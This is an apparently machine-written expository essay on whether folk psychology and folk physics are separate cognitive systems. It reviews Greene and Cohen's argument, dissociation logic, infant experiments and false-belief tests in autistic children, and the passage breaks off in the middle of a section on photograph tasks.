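# Folk Psychology and Folk Physics as Separate Cognitive Systems: Evidence from Autism and from Errors about Motion

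## The claim of two systems, and what would count as evidence for it

Folk psychology is the everyday ability to explain and predict what people do from their beliefs, desires, goals and feelings. When a woman stops at her front door, pats her pockets and goes back upstairs, anyone watching supposes that she wants her keys and thinks she left them there. Folk physics is the everyday ability to explain and predict how inanimate objects move and interact. It lets a person see at a glance that a stack of books is about to topple. Psychologists also call these abilities intuitive psychology and intuitive physics, and they use "theory of mind" for the part of folk psychology they test most often, attributing mental states to oneself and others.

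Both definitions are broad. In *Studies of Theory of Mind* (2001), Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues include in folk psychology everything from noticing that someone is looking at you to sensing what would be inappropriate to say. Their folk physics ranges from an infant's expectations about solid objects to an older child's understanding of mechanics. They concede that neither ability is likely to depend on a single mental process.

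Many psychologists and philosophers nevertheless hold that two separate mental systems do this work. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, psychologists then at Princeton University, made a well-known case for this view.

### Greene and Cohen's argument

*For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (Greene and Cohen, 2004) is mainly about punishment, and its argument for two systems takes up little more than a page. Mice and people move around on their own, while rocks, puddles and blocks of wood do not. Because these things behave so differently, Greene and Cohen think it makes evolutionary sense for animals to have separate systems for dealing with them. This is only a reason to look for such systems, and they offer four findings as signs that the systems exist.

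Greene and Cohen begin with a film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which a big triangle, a little triangle and a little circle move around a screen. Viewers see the big triangle trying to harm the circle and the little triangle trying to protect it, and some call the big triangle a bully. They see this social drama even though they know they are watching shapes. Greene and Cohen then turn to a patient whose amygdala, a brain structure important for social cognition, was damaged on both sides. When Andrea Heberlein showed her the film, she described it in completely asocial terms, although her visual and verbal abilities were intact.

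Greene and Cohen next cite autism, writing that autistic people are particularly bad at problems that require folk psychology but do very well at problems about how physical objects, such as the parts of a machine, behave. Their last piece of evidence is a mistake about motion. Many people say that a ball shot out of a curved tube lying on a flat surface will keep curving, but it rolls straight. Because the error is systematic, Greene and Cohen infer that people bring a fair amount of implicit theory to what they see of the physical world.

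Greene and Cohen conclude from this evidence that it is "at least plausible" that people have distinguishable systems for folk physics and folk psychology. They add that the two seem to have different ontologies, meaning different inventories of what kinds of things and causes exist. Folk physics deals with chunks of matter that have no purposes of their own, while folk psychology deals with unseen features of minds, such as beliefs and intentions. Greene and Cohen also say that people intuitively take a mind to be an uncaused causer, something that starts events without earlier physical causes making it do so, and they trace the problem of free will to this idea.

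Of the four findings, only the autism evidence compares the two abilities in the same people, so the case for two systems rests mostly on it. The film and the patient bear only on folk psychology, since Greene and Cohen mention no test of the patient's folk physics. The curved tube bears only on folk physics, and a person can hold a mistaken theory of motion whether or not it belongs to a special system. Greene and Cohen describe no experiment that tests the further step from two systems to two ontologies.

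### What "separate" can mean

Two abilities are separate in the weakest sense if they have different subject matter. As Baron-Cohen and colleagues point out, this is close to true by definition for folk psychology and folk physics, since people use one to look for mental causes and the other to look for physical causes. But chess and French grammar also differ in subject matter, and that doesn't show that a chess player who speaks French has a separate mental device for each.

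A stronger claim is that the two systems rely on different mechanisms, so that one could fail while the other kept working. How different the mechanisms must be depends on what one counts as a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* gives a demanding standard, a list of nine features that the philosopher Jerry Fodor drew up in 1983. A Fodorian module handles one domain, works fast and whether or not the person wants it to, draws on little of what the rest of the mind knows, and breaks down in characteristic ways. The philosopher Martin Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) describes a looser notion, in which modules need only be somewhat independent components, like the parts of a stereo system. Greene and Cohen do not say which notion they mean.

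In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) explains why we cannot infer separate mechanisms from differences in subject matter. He describes a "Library Model" of the mind, in which one general-purpose reasoner consults many specialised bodies of information. If an autistic person fails a test of belief understanding, a believer in modules will say that a theory-of-mind mechanism is impaired. On the Library Model, the reasoner may be intact and the fault may lie in the information it consults. Samuels reviewed the evidence then available from autism and from Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that affects spatial abilities much more than social ones, and found that it fitted both accounts. Localised brain damage would not obviously decide between them either, because the brain might store each body of information in a different place.

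Brain imaging faces a similar difficulty, because a region can respond more to physical events than to social ones without being dedicated to physical reasoning. In *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, Maione and Liu (2026) scanned 28 adults and identified regions that respond more to objects colliding than to agents chasing each other. Those regions responded just as strongly to the extra load of a hard spatial memory task.

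The remaining claim concerns *ontology*, and either it or the claim about mechanisms could be true without the other. Samuels's single reasoner could consult one book that lists only bodies and forces and another that lists beliefs and desires, which would give two ontologies and one mechanism. Conversely, the processes that guide a hand to a cup might be quite distinct from those that recognise it as a cup, even though both deal with solid objects.

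Two systems can differ without conflicting, just as a weather forecaster who talks about fronts doesn't contradict a chemist who talks about molecules. They conflict only if they make incompatible assumptions about the same thing. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (2025) summarises the psychologist Paul Bloom's proposal that this happens when someone reaches for a cup of coffee. According to intuitive physics, a solid object such as a hand does not move until something touches it, but according to intuitive psychology, the hand moved because its owner wanted coffee. People might ease the tension by deciding that minds are exempt from physics.

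They might not need to, however. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, model folk psychology as a small programming language with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", and use an existing simulator of moving bodies to stand in for folk physics. Neither piece of software contains the other's concepts. The researchers then modelled an observer who watches a figure jump in a partly hidden scene and has to work out whether there is a wall. The psychology program calls the simulator to find out where each possible movement would lead and, on the assumption that the figure would not waste effort, infers that a wall is probably there. The combination works even though the software's developers had never communicated with each other. Greene and Cohen suspect that the two human systems "may ultimately be incapable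 of negotiation". The model shows by example that different ontologies do not make that outcome inevitable. It is not evidence that people have two systems, because Chandra and colleagues take that claim from earlier research.

### Dissociations, and the problem of the harder test

Psychologists who want to argue for separate mechanisms usually look for a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and another is spared in the same people. In a double dissociation, one person or group has only the first ability impaired, and another has only the second impaired. Davies gives a famous example from memory research. After brain surgery, the patient HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat back six digits. After a head injury, KF could not reliably repeat even two digits, but he learned new material normally. Most theorists of the 1960s thought that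 information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, and when the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he told his colleague that such a case was theoretically impossible.

A single dissociation is much weaker evidence. To see why, suppose that people have one general reasoning ability, on a scale from 0 to 10, and use it for everything. On an easy physics test, each unit of ability earns 5 points, up to a maximum of 20. On a hard psychology test, each unit earns only 2 points, so a perfect 20 takes all 10 units.

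| Group | General ability | Physics score | Psychology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Group A | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Group B | no value fits | 10 | 20 |

Group A has lost half of its general ability. Its psychology score has halved, but its physics score is still perfect because the physics test is too easy to reveal the loss. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily conclude that a folk-psychology system was damaged, even though the example contains no such system.

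A single ability cannot explain group B's scores. Its physics score of 10 requires an ability of 2, but its psychology score of 20 requires an ability of 10. The same problem arises under any scoring rules in which more ability never lowers a score. Group B's lower physics score would mean that it has less ability than group A, so it could not score higher than group A in psychology.

Davies, following Shallice, warns that one group can do better in physics than in psychology, and another group the reverse, even if both tests depend on a single ability. Suppose that as this ability declines, psychology scores fall steadily, while physics scores stay high at first and then drop sharply. A mildly affected group might score 19 in physics and 14 in psychology, and a severely affected group 3 and 6. This looks like a double dissociation, but one ability still explains all the scores because the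 severely affected group is worse at both tests. A double dissociation requires one group to score higher than the other in physics and lower in psychology.

Kamps, Julian and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating intuitive physics from intuitive psychology*, apply this reasoning to autism. They argue that impaired folk psychology with typical folk physics is only a single dissociation, so one mechanism for causal inference might still underlie both, with psychology the harder case. They therefore looked for the reverse profile in Williams syndrome. Autism alone could also answer this objection if autistic people did better than a fair comparison group at folk physics and worse at folk psychology, because the two groups' scores would then cross. So it matters a good deal whether autistic people's folk physics is superior or merely intact.

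Even a clear double dissociation does not prove that there are two separate systems. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew no anatomy might infer that there are two digestive systems, although nearly all of the same machinery digests both foods. Davies accepts that other explanations are always possible. He treats a double dissociation like any other scientific evidence, as adding support to the theory that explains it best.

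Autism also raises a problem for this reasoning, which developed from studies of adults with brain injuries and assumes that damage removes one component and leaves the others unchanged. Autism and Williams syndrome affect development from early on. Kamps and colleagues discuss Annette Karmiloff-Smith's objection that people with Williams syndrome may do the same tasks by qualitatively different means. If they do, their scores are poor evidence of how other people's minds are divided.

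### Correlations and fair comparisons

Another approach is to give both kinds of test to many people and see whether the scores go together. A correlation coefficient runs from −1, where high scores on one test always go with low scores on the other, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to +1, where they rise together. Baron-Cohen and colleagues set out what to expect:

- If the abilities are independent, every combination of high and low scores should turn up, and the correlation should be about zero.
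- If there is a trade-off, people who are strong in one should tend to be weak in the other, and the correlation should be negative.
- If the abilities have a shared basis, the correlation should be positive.

Scores on two tests can easily correlate positively, because attention and patience help with any test and children improve with age. In a sample that mixes six-year-olds with twelve-year-olds, both scores will rise together even if they are unrelated among children of the same age. Baron-Cohen and colleagues therefore call for separate norms at each mental age, meaning the age at which a typical child reaches a given level of general ability.

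A negative correlation is harder to interpret than the list suggests. Baron-Cohen and colleagues say in their abstract that an inverse relation would imply a single mechanism, but in their discussion they associate a single system with a positive correlation. Two mechanisms could also produce a trade-off if, for example, children who spend their time on machines get less practice with people. So a negative correlation is evidence against independence, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms there are.

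Age and general ability are especially important to consider in research on autism. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social interaction and communication from early life and involves repetitive behaviour, intense interests or a strong need for sameness. Some autistic people have an intellectual disability, but many do not. Under the 1994 criteria, Asperger syndrome meant meeting the criteria for autism with no history of delay in language or general cognitive development. In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association merged it into a single diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder. Results from older Asperger samples therefore come from one part of the spectrum and may not hold for the rest.

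An autistic ten-year-old with a mental age of six will probably do worse than typical ten-year-olds on most tests, so a low score on a test of folk psychology is little evidence of a specific problem there. Typical six-year-olds are at about the same general level, but the autistic child has had four more years of handling objects and may look gifted at physics for that reason alone. Baron-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a 1986 study, in which autistic children were better than controls of the same mental age at ordering picture stories about physical events. The study had no control group of the same actual age, so the advantage may have come from being older.

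The age gap can be much wider than four years. *Executive Function in Fragile X Syndrome*, a review of research on another genetic condition, gives the example of a 30-year-old with a mental age of five who is matched with a six-year-old. Matching by IQ avoids such pairs because IQ is scored relative to people of the same age, but it is possible only where the two groups' IQs overlap. Some researchers instead use two comparison groups, one of the same age and one at the same developmental level, as in *Sensory Processing of Time and Space in Autistic Children* (2025). If an autistic group did better than both at folk physics, the result would be hard to explain by age or general ability.

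## Agents and matter as two kinds of thing: theories and infant experiments

Philosophers and psychologists had developed the idea of two ontologies in some detail before Greene and Cohen used it. Developmental psychologists have tested parts of it on babies, who have had little time to learn what adults believe about minds and matter.

### The contents of each system

In 1874, the philosopher Franz Brentano argued that every mental phenomenon is about something, which he called its object. A belief can be about the weather and a fear can be about dogs, but a stone isn't about anything. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and it covers far more than intending to do things. Brentano was classifying phenomena, not explaining how ordinary people predict one another.

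Daniel Dennett's "stances" are methods of prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer works out its next move from its circuits and the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out what it ought to do. Between these is the design stance, which relies on what a thing is for, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. The physical and intentional stances both apply to the same computer, so having two methods of prediction isn't enough to show that there are two kinds of thing. A psychologist who thinks the mind has two ontologies must also explain how it decides what belongs in each.

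In 1990, David Premack proposed that infants see a thing as intentional if it starts and stops by itself, and look for an outside cause if it moves only when something else acts on it. Self-propulsion is probably only one cue among several. Beier and Carey (2013) describe redundant ways infants identify an agent, such as by whether it looks like a person and whether it responds to what others do.

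In a 1994 chapter, Alan Leslie proposed two mechanisms, a Theory of Body mechanism (ToBy) and a Theory of Mind Mechanism (ToMM). ToBy deals with solid bodies and treats a collision as one body passing force to another. One part of ToMM represents agents as perceiving things and pursuing goals. Another part, which Leslie thought emerged during the second year of life, represents attitudes such as believing and pretending. These attitudes need special handling because "Mother pretends that this banana is a telephone" can be true even though no banana is a telephone.

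Leslie's ToBy also covers agents, because it distinguishes bodies that have their own renewable source of force from bodies that must get it from outside. A person who crosses a room is therefore mechanically distinct from an object that needs a push, even before any goal or belief is considered. If Leslie is right, seeing something move without a push gives an infant no reason to think that the motion has a non-physical cause.

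Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge has guided much of the infant research. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, argue that later skills and beliefs build on a small number of separable systems, including one for inanimate objects and one for agents, rather than on a single general-purpose learning system or a huge collection of special-purpose ones. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six systems, up from four, with separate systems for agents, who act on things to reach goals, and social beings, who share experiences and form relationships. Spelke suggests that these two systems compete for a young infant's attention, so that the infant takes a movement either as a goal-directed action or as a social gesture. On this theory, folk psychology alone builds on at least two systems, so folk psychology and folk physics together build on more than two.

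Leslie and Spelke agree on a good deal of what each side contains:

| | Folk physics | Folk psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Solid, bounded bodies | Agents, including people, animals and some animated shapes |
| Properties | Cohesion (a body moves as one piece), solidity, continuous existence | Goals and perceptions, and at some later point beliefs |
| Causes | Contact between bodies, or force passed on by contact | What the agent wants and perceives |
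| Expected behaviour | Connected paths that do not run through other bodies | Efficient action towards the goal |

Infants use fewer physical properties than adults do to reason about objects. Spelke describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey in which familiar objects, such as a toy duck and a child's shoe, came out in turn from opposite sides of one screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, ten-month-olds seemed no more surprised to find one object than two. They noticed the difference between a duck and a shoe but did not use it to work out how many objects there were. On the psychological side, Leslie and Spelke disagree about beliefs. Leslie builds the capacity to represent them into ToMM, while Spelke includes mental states among the things about which young children learn new concepts.

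### What longer looking can show

Babies cannot say what they expect, so researchers usually measure how long they look. They show a baby one event repeatedly until the baby looks at it for less time, which psychologists call habituation, and then alternate two altered versions. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, describe an earlier study in which an object rolled behind a screen and the screen then rose to show where it had stopped. The experimenters then put a barrier across the object's path. When the screen rose, the object was sometimes in its old place, now beyond the barrier, and sometimes in a new place in front of it. A baby who just likes novelty should look longer at the new place. Babies of two and a half months looked longer at the old place, as they should if they expect solid objects to stop at barriers.

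The design pits novelty against impossibility but doesn't show what the baby represents, because longer looking could mean surprise, interest or confusion. In *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000) note that most researchers had given up Jean Piaget's view that young infants have no representations of hidden objects, but still disagreed about which representations they have, if any.

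Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested whether infants' looking at "impossible" events is just a reaction to novelty. Their preregistered analysis combined 76 studies of infants' physical and psychological reasoning and found that novelty and broken expectations affected looking independently. According to a summary by OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience group at Johns Hopkins University, age best predicted how long babies looked at unexpected events, while how quickly a baby had become bored earlier in the session best predicted looking at visually new ones. This difference is evidence against the idea that both kinds of looking are the same response, although pooling studies can't remove a flaw that many of them share.

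Other measures give mixed support. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, babies' total looking time reflected both novelty and broken expectations, while their social looking reflected only broken expectations. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured whether babies' pupils widened at violations involving action, cohesion, number and solidity, and found no clear effect. They tested only 21 babies, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

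Looking times are also a poor way to find out whether two abilities are independent. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review ten years of ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiments in many laboratories. They warn that a task can work well for a group and still give unreliable scores for individual babies. If the same baby scores differently from one day to the next, a low correlation between an object task and an agent task is weak evidence that the two abilities are independent. So the infant evidence mostly shows what the average baby expects of each kind of thing.

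### Contact, solidity and a weak grip on inertia

Leslie and Stephanie Keeble's 1987 study is the classic test of whether infants see one thing make another move. Some six-month-olds watched a film in which one block slid into another, which moved off at once. Others saw the same film with a short pause before the second block moved. After the infants had habituated, Leslie and Keeble played each group its own film backwards. Reversal changes the direction of motion and the order of events equally in both films, but it swaps the pusher and the pushed only in the film without the pause. The infants who had seen the immediate launch recovered more interest. Direction and timing alone can't easily explain the difference, so the infants probably saw the launch as having a causal structure. The study doesn't show that they thought contact was necessary for movement.

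Greene and Cohen's example of folk physics, the ball that leaves a curved tube, concerns inertia, the tendency of a moving object to keep moving as it was. Spelke and colleagues compared infants' grasp of inertia with their grasp of continuity, the principle that objects move on connected paths and don't pass through one another. Infants watched a foam ball roll diagonally across a table, vanish under a screen at the centre and turn up in the opposite corner. After they habituated, the ball started from a different corner. The screen then rose to show the ball either in a new resting place straight ahead or in its old one, which it could have reached only by making a right-angled turn out of sight. Twelve adults rated these events from +3 (very natural) to −3 (very unnatural), giving the straight path 2.83 and the turn about −2.5.

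The infants gave no sign of agreeing. Sixteen babies aged four and a half months tended to look longer at the straight-ahead outcome, apparently because the position was new. Groups of eight babies aged 6, 8, 10 and 12 months did not look longer at the turn either. The experimenters then placed a barrier in front of one corner and tested 32 more babies, half aged 6 months and half 10 months. These babies looked longer when the ball appeared behind the barrier. They could evidently follow and remember the events, so a confusing display does not explain the earlier failures.

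Michael McCloskey, a psychologist known for his work on curved tubes, suggested a final experiment, in which 61 babies saw two equally new outcomes. The table gives the average share of looking time spent on the "wrong" outcome in each version. A baby with no preference would score 50%.

| Age | Right-angled turn to a familiar place | Right-angled turn, both places new | Ball beyond a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
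| 4.5 months | 42.5% | 52.8% | not tested |
| 6 months | 42.9% | 49.4% | 56.5% |
| 8 months | 47.0% | 58.0% | not tested |
| 10 months | 45.1% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| 12 months | 47.4% | not tested | not tested |

Eight-month-olds looked reliably longer at the turn when both places were new. Ten-month-olds showed the same tendency, but their result was not significant on its own, and the increase between 6 and 8 months was only marginal. Spelke and colleagues conclude that knowledge of inertia emerges slowly in the second half of the first year and that other reactions easily overwhelm it. The exact ages deserve less weight than the contrast with solidity, though the direct comparison for that contrast was also limited, with 32 babies who saw the barrier and only eight who had seen comparable turns.

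The rule in these experiments is weaker than Newton's. Newton's law says that a body keeps going in a straight line unless a force acts on it, whereas Spelke's group tested whether infants expect a moving thing not to change speed or direction *abruptly*. A ball that leaves a tube and follows a gentle curve is consistent with the weaker rule, so a child could master that rule and still grow up to make the curved-tube error. The infant results do count against the idea that people start life with a firm expectation of straight motion, which the sight of a curved tube would have to overcome. Spelke's group also checked published examples of the paths that adults draw in such problems and found none that jumped a gap or ran through another object, so adults' mistakes seem to stay within limits that infants already recognize.

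Infants' actions follow different rules from their looking times. From about four months, babies reaching for a moving object aim ahead of it, along a straight line or a smooth curve, which is consistent with inertia. Yet when they start to search for hidden objects, they search places the object could not have reached without passing through something. Spelke and colleagues infer that separate mechanisms guide reaching and physical reasoning. If so, the mind has at least two systems for dealing with matter, apart from any it has for understanding agents.

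### Goals, and the harder case of beliefs

Amanda Woodward's 1998 study is the best-known evidence that infants see goals. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they habituated, and Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The hand next reached either to the old place for the other toy or to the new place for the same toy. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, but they didn't show this difference when a rod made the same movements.

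*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* raises a simpler explanation for findings of this kind. In that study, nine-month-olds looked longer during familiarisation at the object the agent went for than at the other one. The other object was therefore less familiar, and could have attracted longer looks later for that reason alone. Woodward's comparison with a rod rules this out only if the rod drew as much attention to the toy as the hand did.

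The results of *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, a 1995 study by György Gergely and colleagues, are harder to explain by familiarity. One-year-olds watched an animated circle jump over an obstacle to reach another circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the circle either made the same jump or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. Other infants, who had first seen the same jump with the obstacle out of the way, did not look longer at it. The first group seems to have expected the circle to take the efficient route, even though it had no face or limbs.

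This expectation may depend partly on physics. Spelke reports a 2019 experiment by Shari Liu and colleagues in which three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier to an object, which lit up on contact. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer at the same roundabout reach. The effect disappeared when the film was altered so that the object lit up without the finger touching it. The infants apparently expected the person to be efficient only after seeing her cause something by contact.

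The evidence about beliefs is much less certain. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who left a toy in one place and was absent when it moved to another. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* recounts, the infants looked longer when she came back and searched in the toy's real location than when she searched where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her mistaken belief. Cecilia Heyes argued that perceptual novelty and other low-level processes could explain every such finding. Scott and Baillargeon reject this view in *How fresh a look?*.

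Large replications have since tested a related measure, whether toddlers look towards the place where someone is about to act. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated an influential false-belief study with 160 two-year-olds, and two of the original authors took part. It found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated the action, so their glances could not show whether they understood the belief behind it.

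A ManyBabies project tested a less demanding ability, whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows something from someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that the anticipatory glances of 703 adults differed between the two cases, but those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. In the pilot studies, toddlers had anticipated a person's actions from that person's goal. The results are consistent with an early system that represents goals first and knowledge and belief later, though a toddler might understand what someone knows without looking to the right place before the person acts.

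The first four ManyBabies projects did not repeat the solidity, reaching or obstacle experiments. The closest study tested, in 37 laboratories, whether infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones, as earlier work had reported. McMillan and colleagues report that the results did not support this preference. The pooled analysis by Kunin and colleagues remains the broadest check of the basic findings about objects and goals.

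### Whether infants exempt people from physics

Infants seem to know that people, unlike blocks, can start moving without a push. This belief is correct, or at least harmless. Paul Bloom and two colleagues made the stronger claim that young infants do not see people as material objects at all.

Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn (2004), in *Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?*, adapted a method from Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*. An object passes behind two screens, and in one version it never appears in the gap between them. A single object can't do that, so an infant who expects continuous motion should infer that there are two objects and look longer if the experimenters then reveal only one. Five-month-olds showed this pattern with blocks. With people, they looked equally long at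 one person and at two, whichever kind of motion they had seen. The researchers concluded that infants have "two separate modes of construal", one for inanimate objects and one for humans, but warned that null results need caution.

Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2006), in *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*, offered a more ordinary explanation. Babies often see people leave by one door and come back by another, so the infants may have assumed that the person had taken a hidden route, which breaks no physical law.

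Saxe and colleagues therefore tested solidity, using a setup that allowed no detour. Sixteen five-month-olds watched a real human hand and arm slide along a track and pass behind a small panel, and 18 watched a toy train do the same. In the test, a wall stood behind the panel, either short enough to leave the track clear or long enough to block it. The arm or train stretched back out of sight to the left, so it could not have gone around the wall. In both cases, the hand or train came out on the other side.

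| What the infant saw | Average looking, track clear | Average looking, track blocked | Infants who looked longer at the blocked track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy train | 8.7 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 12 of 18 |
| Human hand | 8.5 seconds | 11.7 seconds | 13 of 16 |

Both groups looked longer at the apparently impossible event. Saxe and colleagues say that infants apply solidity "equally" to hands and trains, a stronger claim than their data support. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.38 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4.2 to 5.0 seconds. The effects were only a little over three seconds, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. It does show that infants still apply solidity when a human body part is involved. Although a hand is not a whole person, Woodward's evidence that infants see human goals also came from hands.

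This result is compatible with two systems. As Saxe and colleagues point out, one system could register a person as an agent while another registers the same person as a solid body. Infants would have to choose between the two only if a further mechanism made each system switch the other off. Spelke likewise holds that agents cannot pass through walls or teleport. So the infant evidence gives some support to two sets of concepts, but little to a division of the world into physical things and people.

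### One learner for both

Alison Gopnik and other supporters of the "theory theory" compare children to scientists, who use the same methods to build and revise theories about different subjects. On this view, babies start with general ways of learning and end up with one body of knowledge about objects and another about minds. They would then expect different things of a hand and a rod because their experience of the two has differed.

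The order in which physical knowledge appears fits this view quite well. All objects move on connected paths, but people and animals change direction on their own, and leaves and doors appear to stop or swerve without warning. A baby who learned from what she saw could therefore pick up continuity before inertia. Spelke and colleagues accept that continuity is the more reliable rule, but they doubt that babies could learn it by watching, because things constantly disappear from a baby's view. They prefer to explain this knowledge by an evolved mechanism. Spelke later cites findings that newly hatched chicks also represent hidden objects as solid and persisting, which leaves much less room for learning, at least in chicks.

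Learning from interrupted views is possible in principle. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* describes a computer model that learned physical principles such as continuity from videos. Its success depended on representing each scene as a set of separate objects, so it too needed some built-in structure, though much less than a ready-made list of physical laws.

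Older children and adults can also set the supposedly fixed principles aside. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, adults and four- to six-year-olds watched a few on-screen events that violated solidity, continuity or the rule that objects interact only by contact. They then revised their predictions about new events, as a learner who weighs evidence should. The experiment doesn't show that they gave up the principles themselves, because people can predict what will happen in a cartoon without changing their beliefs about real objects.

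A general learner could still end up with uneven knowledge. A child who paid little attention to faces and conversation would have less evidence about minds than other children, but just as much about blocks and wheels. That child could then have difficulty specifically with folk psychology, even without having a separate mechanism for it.

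## Tests of belief understanding in autistic people

Greene and Cohen's claim that autistic people are bad at folk psychology rests on a series of experiments. In the first, published in 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a puppet show in London to test a prediction of Leslie's theory of pretending. *The cognitive basis of a biological disorder* (Frith, Morton and Leslie, 1991) illustrates the theory with monks who could eat duck on Fridays if they believed that ducks were fish. To understand the monks, you have to represent "ducks are fish" as their belief and keep it apart from what you know about ducks. A child who understands pretending must likewise keep the pretence apart from the facts. Autistic children do little pretend play. If this is because they lack the mechanism that keeps the two apart, they should also have trouble understanding beliefs.

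Leslie (2000) argues that children could not learn about mental states without such a mechanism. Nobody can see, hear or feel a mental state, and a child who cannot attend to mental states has no obvious way to learn about them.

### Sally's marble

The experimenter acts out a story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, although the child knows that the marble is in the box. Psychologists call this a false-belief test, because the child has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. In a second round, the marble ends up in the experimenter's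 pocket, and a child has to get both rounds right to pass.

| Group | Children | Average age | Verbal mental age | Non-verbal mental age | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 9 years 3 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 5 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typical | 27 | 4 years 5 months | not tested | not tested | 23 (85%) |

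Every child answered the check questions correctly. The 16 autistic children who failed do not seem to have been guessing, since they all pointed to where the marble really was.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith chose comparison groups with lower mental ages than the autistic group, so low general ability is a poor explanation of the autistic children's failures on the belief question. The autistic children scored higher than the children with Down's syndrome on both measures of mental age but much lower on the belief question, a pattern that a single general ability cannot produce. Passing the false-belief test must require something that the mental-age tests don't measure, though not necessarily a mechanism for understanding minds.

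Weak grammar may explain why autistic children fail the false-belief test. Their verbal mental ages came from a vocabulary test, and the psychologist Jill Boucher pointed out in 1989 that autistic children's grammar may lag behind their vocabulary. Leslie and Frith had partly answered this objection in 1988, when they repeated the experiment with real people instead of dolls and added a comparison group of children with specific language impairment. The children with language impairment did well, and the autistic children again did badly.

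### Stories about things and stories about minds

The false-belief test can't show whether autistic children have a specific problem with understanding minds or a general problem with explaining things. As Baron-Cohen and colleagues say, poor folk physics in the same children would have pointed to a general difficulty in building theories. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith followed up their 1985 study by investigating this question in *Mechanical, behavioural and Intentional understanding of picture stories in autistic children* (1986).

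The children had to put the pictures of a short story in order and then tell the story. Some stories were mechanical, with one thing making another move. Others were behavioural and showed people following familiar routines, which a child could order without thinking about anyone's mind. The rest made sense only if the child considered what a character knew. In one of these, a girl puts down her teddy bear, a boy takes it behind her back, and she turns round and is startled to find it gone.

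The autistic children did at least as well as children with Down's syndrome and typical preschoolers on the mechanical and behavioural stories, and often better. They did much worse than both groups on the mental-state stories. When they retold the stories, they used many words for causes and actions but hardly any for mental states.

The study is decent evidence that autistic children have a specific difficulty with stories about people, but it is no evidence that they have a special gift for physics. The autistic children did better than the controls on mechanical stories and worse on stories about people, which appears to support the idea of two systems. However, Baron-Cohen and colleagues later acknowledged that the advantage on mechanical stories might reflect the autistic children's greater age. They still describe the controls as matched for mental age, but this is hard to reconcile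 with the original abstract, which compares "high-ability" autistic children with "low-ability" children with Down's syndrome. Older and abler children should do better on both kinds of story, so age and ability can't easily explain the autistic children's low scores on stories about people.

The mental-state stories might also have been harder for reasons unrelated to minds. Researchers in London later tried to rule this out by matching stories for difficulty and giving them to 45 autistic children, aged 7 to 12, and 27 others. The stories were about people's mental states, other human actions, animals or inanimate nature. Autistic children who had done badly on separate theory-of-mind tests did worse than the comparison group on every type except nature. Of these three types, their difficulty was greatest with mental states and smallest with animals. They therefore had trouble even with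 stories about living agents that required no thought about mental states, which is a wider problem than we would expect from damage to a belief mechanism alone. The pattern is closer to Greene and Cohen's division between agents and inanimate things.

### Photographs and signs

A stricter control would keep everything in the false-belief test except the need to reason about a mind. *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes a 1990 test by the psychologist Debbie Zaitchik that came close to this. Sally puts a ball in a basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it. Anne then moves the ball to a box. Before the child sees the picture, the experimenter asks where the ball will be in it.

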